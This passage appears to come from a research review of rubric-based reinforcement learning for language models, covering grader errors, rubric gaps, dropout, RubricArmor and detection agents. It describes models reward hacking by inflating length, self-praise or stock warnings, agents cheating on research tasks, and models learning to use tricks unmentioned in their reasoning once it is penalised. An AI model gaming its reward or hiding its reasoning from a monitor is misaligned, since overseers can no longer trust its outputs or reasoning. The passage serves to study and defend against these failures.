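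In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. That is weak evidence, because any two curves that rise and level off together will correlate strongly. The timing is better evidence. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medicine with the weak grader, stopping at that point would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score for any of the three model sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training score was highest. So the signal worked, although the possible loss in these runs was small.

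The gap could also close if the replies written with the rubric in view got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel and found those replies consistently good. In medicine, they scored between 75% and 83% throughout, and the 75% came from the untrained model. Showing the untrained model the criteria thus produced about twice the highest score that training with the weak grader reached without them. However, the gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the criteria, not whether they were worth absorbing.

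### Hacking with a known cause

An ordinary grader has many biases at once, so researchers can rarely tell which one a model has exploited or when it started doing so. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a bias of their own in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded replies by the rubric. Another looked for a particular feature, such as praise for the reply itself, and added 0.5 to the score if the feature was present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the sum and tracked the two parts separately.

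The experiments covered four features on two sets of tasks: health questions from HealthBench and requests with detailed instructions. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, it didn't learn to use a fixed layout in health answers or to add blessings to its responses on the instruction tasks, probably because it rarely did either before training.

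Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which the total score had pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring replies.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and similar phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words or phrases | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words or phrases | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
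| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor replies during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies. A feature that often accompanies good work earns rewards along with it and spreads early. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor replies, which tended to score badly on the rubric, so the model took far longer to learn that self-praise earned a reward. There were only six runs, but the relationship held when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger. A developer who finds no self-praise at step 400 could easily conclude that the grader is safe.

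Once hacking began, the feature usually became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The three-part layout spread more slowly, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to use each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A more capable model would presumably produce the layout more easily and exploit it faster.

Hacking also undid much of the benefit of training. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it was trained without a bonus, but only to 44.4 with the bonus for particular phrases and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, the test of general chat, changed much less, and the model that learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored slightly higher there than the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect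 that the Arena-Hard grader also gave higher scores for some of the same habits.

The researchers knew when hacking began, so they could also test ways of detecting it. Their detection agent receives the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores from a training run, but not the separate bonus. It compares early replies with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, at a cost of about five cents per run. In five runs, its estimated start was within 16 steps of the reference date. For the layout, it was 82 steps late, but the layout had spread so gradually that any start date was debatable. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

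The agent was better at identifying when the hacking began than what caused it. In the health run that rewarded phrases such as "feel free to ask", it quoted the phrase as evidence but labelled the problem excessive length. A developer who acted on that label might penalise long replies and leave the bias in place. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real biases are also more complicated than a bonus for one feature.

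### Stronger graders

A better grader removed most of the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but about a fifth of the newly credited criteria still did not deserve credit by the panel's standard. Judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's replies, though this has to do with the rubric itself, not with mistakes in applying it.

A strong grader can also make exploitation harder to see. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which models exploited graders that don't reason before answering, whatever the graders' size. Training with reasoning graders produced replies that also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch such problems, and these replies had a win rate of 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. If a model learns a trick that works on strong graders generally, the trick will also fool a reference panel.

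Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, question whether developers need expensive graders. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to twelve different graders, and had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score the results. Graders that agreed more with these three reference models didn't reliably train better models. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on a mixed set of HealthBench questions when trained with gpt-oss-20B as the grader, and 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20, even though Grok agreed less with the reference models.

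Two other graders show that similar agreement on ordinary replies can go with very different training results. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference models about equally on difficult health questions (an F₁ of 0.76). Gemma was one of the best training graders, but Qwen3-8B got worse when it was trained on its own grades of its replies. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of replies and didn't track the graders' mistakes during training, so they can't say why the results differed. Qwen3-8B may have learned to exploit its own grading mistakes. Another possible explanation is that learning depends on ranking several replies to the same prompt correctly, which a grader can do even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

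Grading 1,000 health tasks cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all the tests, models trained with Gemma came within one point of those trained with the best grader for each test. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing these results, and they never trained a model with Claude because it would have cost too much. Their results also don't show that GPT-4o-mini is a good enough grader, since a cheap grader from 2026 can be much better than a cheap one from 2024. LFM2 24B, the weakest grader they trained with, made their smallest model worse than it had been before training.

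The choice of grader matters even if the rubric stays the same, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found. A developer who edits the rubric therefore controls only some of what the model learns, and the rest depends on how the grader interprets the rubric. The paper uses several graders during training and makes their disagreement part of the reward.

### Hiding criteria at random

If a fixed rubric gives points for "well organised" at every training step, and a tidy summary at the top always satisfies the grader, the model will learn to start every reply with one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the criteria less predictable. At each step, it removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All the replies to one prompt in that step face the same criteria, so that their scores are comparable.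 Testing uses the full rubric.

The mathematics shows which replies this affects most. Suppose a reply is ahead of its group's average by uₖ points on criterion k. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, the reply's total lead has

mean (1 − f) Σ uₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σ uₖ².

One reply might lead by 6 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of six. With f at 0.5, both keep an average lead of 3 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 3 points for the first reply and about 1.2 for the second. Dropout makes the reward for a one-criterion trick unreliable, while a reply that is better in many ways still does well at most steps. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

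They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested them every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per word, provided the reference scores. The table gives each model's best reference score without dropout, then the average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | Best without dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
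|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the 8B model's science score peaked around step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. By then, all its science replies reached the maximum length, and late replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. With 50% dropout, the score still fell 16.4 points, so dropout slows the decline without stopping it. In all six rows, the best score without dropout is higher than either late score with it, so a developer who can find the peak would do better to stop training there. Dropout is more useful when looking for the peak isn't practical, because it needs no extra grading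 and only a small change to the program.

The gains in medicine are also uncertain. Nearly every setting had only one training run, but Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2, 3 points above the model without dropout, but the repeat scored 23.1, which is no gain. The 8B model's improvement of 6 to 7 points in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it also needs repeating.

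Dropping too many criteria can lower the score. In medicine, the 8B model's late score was 0.5 points lower with 60% dropout than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. Giving more weight to the criteria on which replies differed most, which concentrates the reward instead of spreading it, lowered the score by 1.2 points. These differences are small, and the repeated run is again a reason to treat them with caution.

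Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy of a requirement can still earn points when the other is hidden. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. In the reported comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points for every model size and subject. However, the 2.8-point lead comes from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout led by 1.1 points.

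The grouping can miss obvious duplicates. One medical rubric covers the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the reply to say the injury is most common between ages 2 and 3, and another requires the exact interval "2 to 3 years" in a separate sentence. The procedure put them in different groups, so a reply can still earn points for the interval when either criterion is hidden.

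Random dropping must keep three of the fever rubric's four criteria, so each criterion would be missing from about a quarter of the steps. In the steps without the dosage criterion, a dangerous dose would not be penalized. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this. Dropping a badly written criterion some of the time also doesn't fix it. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this point about methods that act during training, and instead tries to correct the rubric before training starts.

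## What a rubric leaves out

The second of the five premises is that the written criteria cover the goal. A grader could apply all four fever criteria correctly and still give full marks to a reply that also tells the parent to put the child in an ice bath, because no criterion mentions ice baths. Training makes such gaps more serious, because a model can learn to score higher on the listed criteria in ways that make its replies worse in other respects.

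### The same replies with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model they had trained with the strong grader, where grading mistakes had less effect. They compared its replies to 500 prompts with the original model's. The three models from the reference panel judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. Without the rubric, they rated both replies from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall, rating each pair in both orders.

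The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Leaving out ties, the majority of judges switched from the trained model to the original on 304 of 432 prompts without the rubric. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
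| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The replies had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which explains the drop in conciseness. The added length may also explain much of the drop in factual correctness, because the judges' scale is based on the number of errors. A reply with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If one claim in 20 is wrong, a reply with 20 claims contains one error on average and a reply with 60 contains three, so the longer reply scores lower even though each claim is just as reliable. The correlations fit this explanation. Among replies to the same prompt during training, those that met more criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more wrong claims (0.18), but the share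 of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with meeting more criteria (−0.03). A parent would still come across more errors in the longer reply.

In a comparison of all four training runs, the overall rating fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. The drop was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons when the judges had no rubric.

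The judges without a rubric still had some guidance. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a reply listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This is reasonable advice for medicine, but it favours the original model's short replies, and judges who cared most about completeness might have chosen differently. No physicians compared the two models' replies. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting, so they can't say how much the results vary from run to run.

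### Why merits are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the criteria give points for. A presence criterion gives points for something the reply contains, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence criterion gives points for avoiding something, such as errors or invented details. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

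| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: states a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Presence: lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Presence: style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Presence: includes a safety warning | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Presence: mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
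| Absence: avoids a particular fault | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Absence: is factually correct | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The largest gain was on criteria for safety warnings, which a model can often meet by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. Presence criteria as a whole rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The imbalance is hard to avoid. A physician can list most of what a good reply to the parent should contain, but not every way it could go wrong. The reply could recommend an ice bath, aspirin, or two medicines that contain the same drug, and each error would need its own criterion. A general criterion such as "Contains no incorrect medical advice" covers all three, but to apply it, the grader has to check every claim in the reply against its own knowledge.

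A general yes/no criterion for accuracy can also favor long replies, because a reply can fail it only once. Suppose each additional claim has a 10% chance of meeting some other criterion worth 3 points, so it adds 0.3 points on average. Once the grader notices one error, the reply loses its points for accuracy. Each further claim still adds 0.3 points on average, and further errors don't lower the score.

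The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. For the same prompt, replies that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. A direct test would train one model on the existing rubrics and another on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested such experiments but did not run them.

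Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria, and got a milder result. Leaving out ties, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of conversations, while judges who didn't see it preferred the original on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But that balance couldn't have affected the trained model, which had learned from RubricHub's rubrics, or the judges who saw no rubric. The overall rating more likely fell less because the replies became only 1.7 times as long.

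### Graders that prefer machine-written text

Research that Meta published in September 2026 is a reason for caution about training models on the verdicts of judges that have no rubric. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta's researchers took published computer science papers, removed a section such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

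Rubrics strengthened the preference for machine-written text. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each section, the machine-written version scored higher every time. Meta's explanation, much like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, is that the criteria rewarded breadth and fluent prose and penalised human authors for things they had left out on purpose. An author may keep a minor result out of the introduction so that readers notice the main one. A criterion that requires the minor result penalises this choice, and few rubrics reward it.

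Meta's remedy is to revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections score higher than the machine's. In a first trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, this took four rounds. After seven rounds, the experts' sections led by an average of 2.76 points on the five papers held back for checking, where the machine's had originally led by 4.2. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with rubrics written this way. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the trained model scored 9.6 on paper sections under the least favourable of three such rubrics. Its stories improved from 2.8 to 8.2, but its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below the 7.9 that GPT-5.6 scored without this training.

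People made only 38 judgements in the study. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. None of the 38 compared a machine's text with an expert's, so the study's assumption that the experts' sections are better is untested. The assumption is fair for most published papers, but a rubric revised until human writing wins could also reward features that merely mark a text as human. Meta acknowledges that its rubrics may favour its own model, and Novaknown reports that nobody outside the company has tested the method.

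### Penalties and criteria that change during training

The most obvious remedy is to add negative criteria for the faults that training produces. If the model starts to recommend ice baths, a developer can take off 5 points for it. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the grader has to recognise it reliably. RubricHub's HealthBench score was lower with negative criteria, but HealthBench also grades by rubric, so the score doesn't show whether the criteria made the replies more accurate or concise. Nobody has tested negative criteria on the models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which were trained with rubrics that had only positive weights.

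Another idea is to keep writing criteria while the model trains. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work on online elicitation, which obtains new criteria by comparing pairs of answers, and on DR Tulu, a system for research questions that trains with evolving rubrics. Both address the problem that people writing a rubric before training can't anticipate habits the model acquires later. For the fever question, comparing an early reply with a late one might show that the late one has three paragraphs of stock warnings, which a new criterion could penalise.

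Criteria written during training can cover faults that nobody foresaw, but the comparison still depends on the judge rating the longer reply as worse. A judge with the preferences Meta found could write a criterion that rewards the stock warnings. Changing the criteria also makes progress harder to track, since 70% on this week's rubric may be better or worse than 70% on last week's. A developer would still need a fixed test, scored by other graders or by people, to know whether the replies had improved.

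### Separating excellent answers from good ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a grader's mistakes matter most among the best replies, because training keeps moving a model towards the replies that score highest. If the grader mixes up the 50 worst of 100 replies, little changes, because training moves the model away from all of them. But if it can't tell an excellent reply from a very good one, its scores no longer guide training reliably where the model is improving.

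A weak model rarely writes excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues take examples from other sources, such as stronger models. Training directly on these examples could teach the scoring system to reward the stronger model's quirks. Written criteria are less sensitive to those quirks, so they compare strong and varied answers and write down what distinguishes the best. They report that using these criteria substantially reduces reward hacking.

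This procedure improves the rubric where answers are already good, but it can miss serious faults. None of the strong replies to the parent would recommend an ice bath, so comparing them would never produce a criterion against recommending one.

### Looking for gaps before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for these faults on purpose. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written from the prompt alone and repeats two steps:

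1. A model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious flaw. A grader checks that the answer really earns full marks, and another call to a model checks that the flaw is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
2. A model revises the rubric. The flawed answer must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the revision catches the flaw without damaging the valid criteria.

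In one example, about the capital of France, the first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the city's location. For the fever question, the first step might produce the reply with the ice bath. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues used the rubrics to choose the better answer in each pair across nine sets of answer pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 mini did the grading. Rubrics written from the prompt alone picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor was less accurate without the flawed answers. Its accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws, and to 72.8% when the model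 wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate flaw.

The average number of criteria per rubric on JudgeBench rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most revisions must have sharpened or replaced existing criteria. This is encouraging after the 30-item lists that other methods produced. But the benefit depends on the model that writes the rubrics. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first attempts were already right 85.4% of the time.

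The researchers also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real requests. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tests of general chat, judged by GPT-4.1. Each test has a second version that corrects for a judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted replies.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
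| None (original model) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

Yang and colleagues treat RubricArmor's lead after correcting for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. But the correction also cuts RubricArmor's gain on AlpacaEval from 11.9 points to 4.7. It halves the gain for Qwen3-4B and barely changes it for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The better rubrics therefore still seem to have rewarded length in two of the three models.

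The study did not track how much undeserved credit the models earned during training, or repeat Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with and without the rubric. The flaws that one model invents in seven rounds may differ from those a model finds over thousands of training steps. RubricArmor also depends on the judge recognising serious flaws, so the rubric will continue to allow an ice bath if the judge doesn't flag it.

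### What an output rubric cannot see

These repairs all improve the list of criteria, but even with a perfect list, a grader can judge only what it sees. If the parent doesn't mention that the child has a kidney disease, a dose that is right for most children could be harmful for this one. A criterion can reward the reply for asking about other illnesses, but the grader still won't know what the parent would have answered.

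This problem is larger for agents that carry out long tasks, because their final reports leave out most of what they did. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent at Meta build tests for other AI agents and revise them over ten rounds to make them harder. The agent couldn't judge whether a test was good from the other agents' scores alone, because a broken task, an impossible requirement, a faulty grader or invented source material lowers scores just as a difficult question does.

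The researchers therefore added a reviewer that could inspect the agent's files. In one case, the agent's records cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the saved file contained only the home page of a school of public health. The reference would have looked ordinary to someone who read only the list of sources. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, Muse Spark 1.1, so access to the files probably mattered more here than an independent point of view.

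A grader with access to the whole record can still miss cheating. Li and colleagues also built HackBench, which tests whether models can find the commands a research agent used to cheat. On average, 70% of the commands flagged by the best model, Claude Opus 5, were part of a cheat (precision), and it found 73% of all such commands (recall). A grader that reads only the agent's final report would have much less evidence.

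Motives are even harder to grade. One model might name the urgent signs because training has made it careful about children's health in general. Another might name them because it has learned to recognise questions that resemble graded ones. If both write the same reply, they get the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour the first model, even though the second may be less careful when it doesn't recognise the situation.

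A grader could look for motives in the model's chain of thought, because a model that plans to exploit the rubric sometimes writes the plan down there. Summarising earlier research, Li and colleagues note that monitoring this reasoning can catch reward hacking but becomes fragile if training optimises against the monitor. Suppose the grader takes off points whenever the reasoning mentions a trick. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the trick, or by using it without mentioning it, which also keeps the points the trick earns. After enough training, reasoning that mentions no tricks no longer shows that the model behaved well. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore has good reason to hide it from the grader that sets the reward.

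The problem of coverage also applies to whole situations left out of training. The reward depends only on the prompts that the developer included and the model's replies to them. A model could give excellent answers to direct medical questions, yet say nothing useful when a parent asks for a bedtime story and mentions that the child has been too hot and drowsy to drink. The developer can add such prompts, but only after thinking of them.

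Some harm appears only across many replies. Advice to see a doctor may be sensible in each reply that contains it, but if every answer about health ends with it, readers may learn to skip it, including a parent whose child needs a doctor that night. A rubric for a single reply gives points for the advice each time. Similarly, someone who wants help with a harmful project can split it into questions that look harmless and ask each one in a separate conversation. A grader that sees one conversation at a time could correctly pass every answer.
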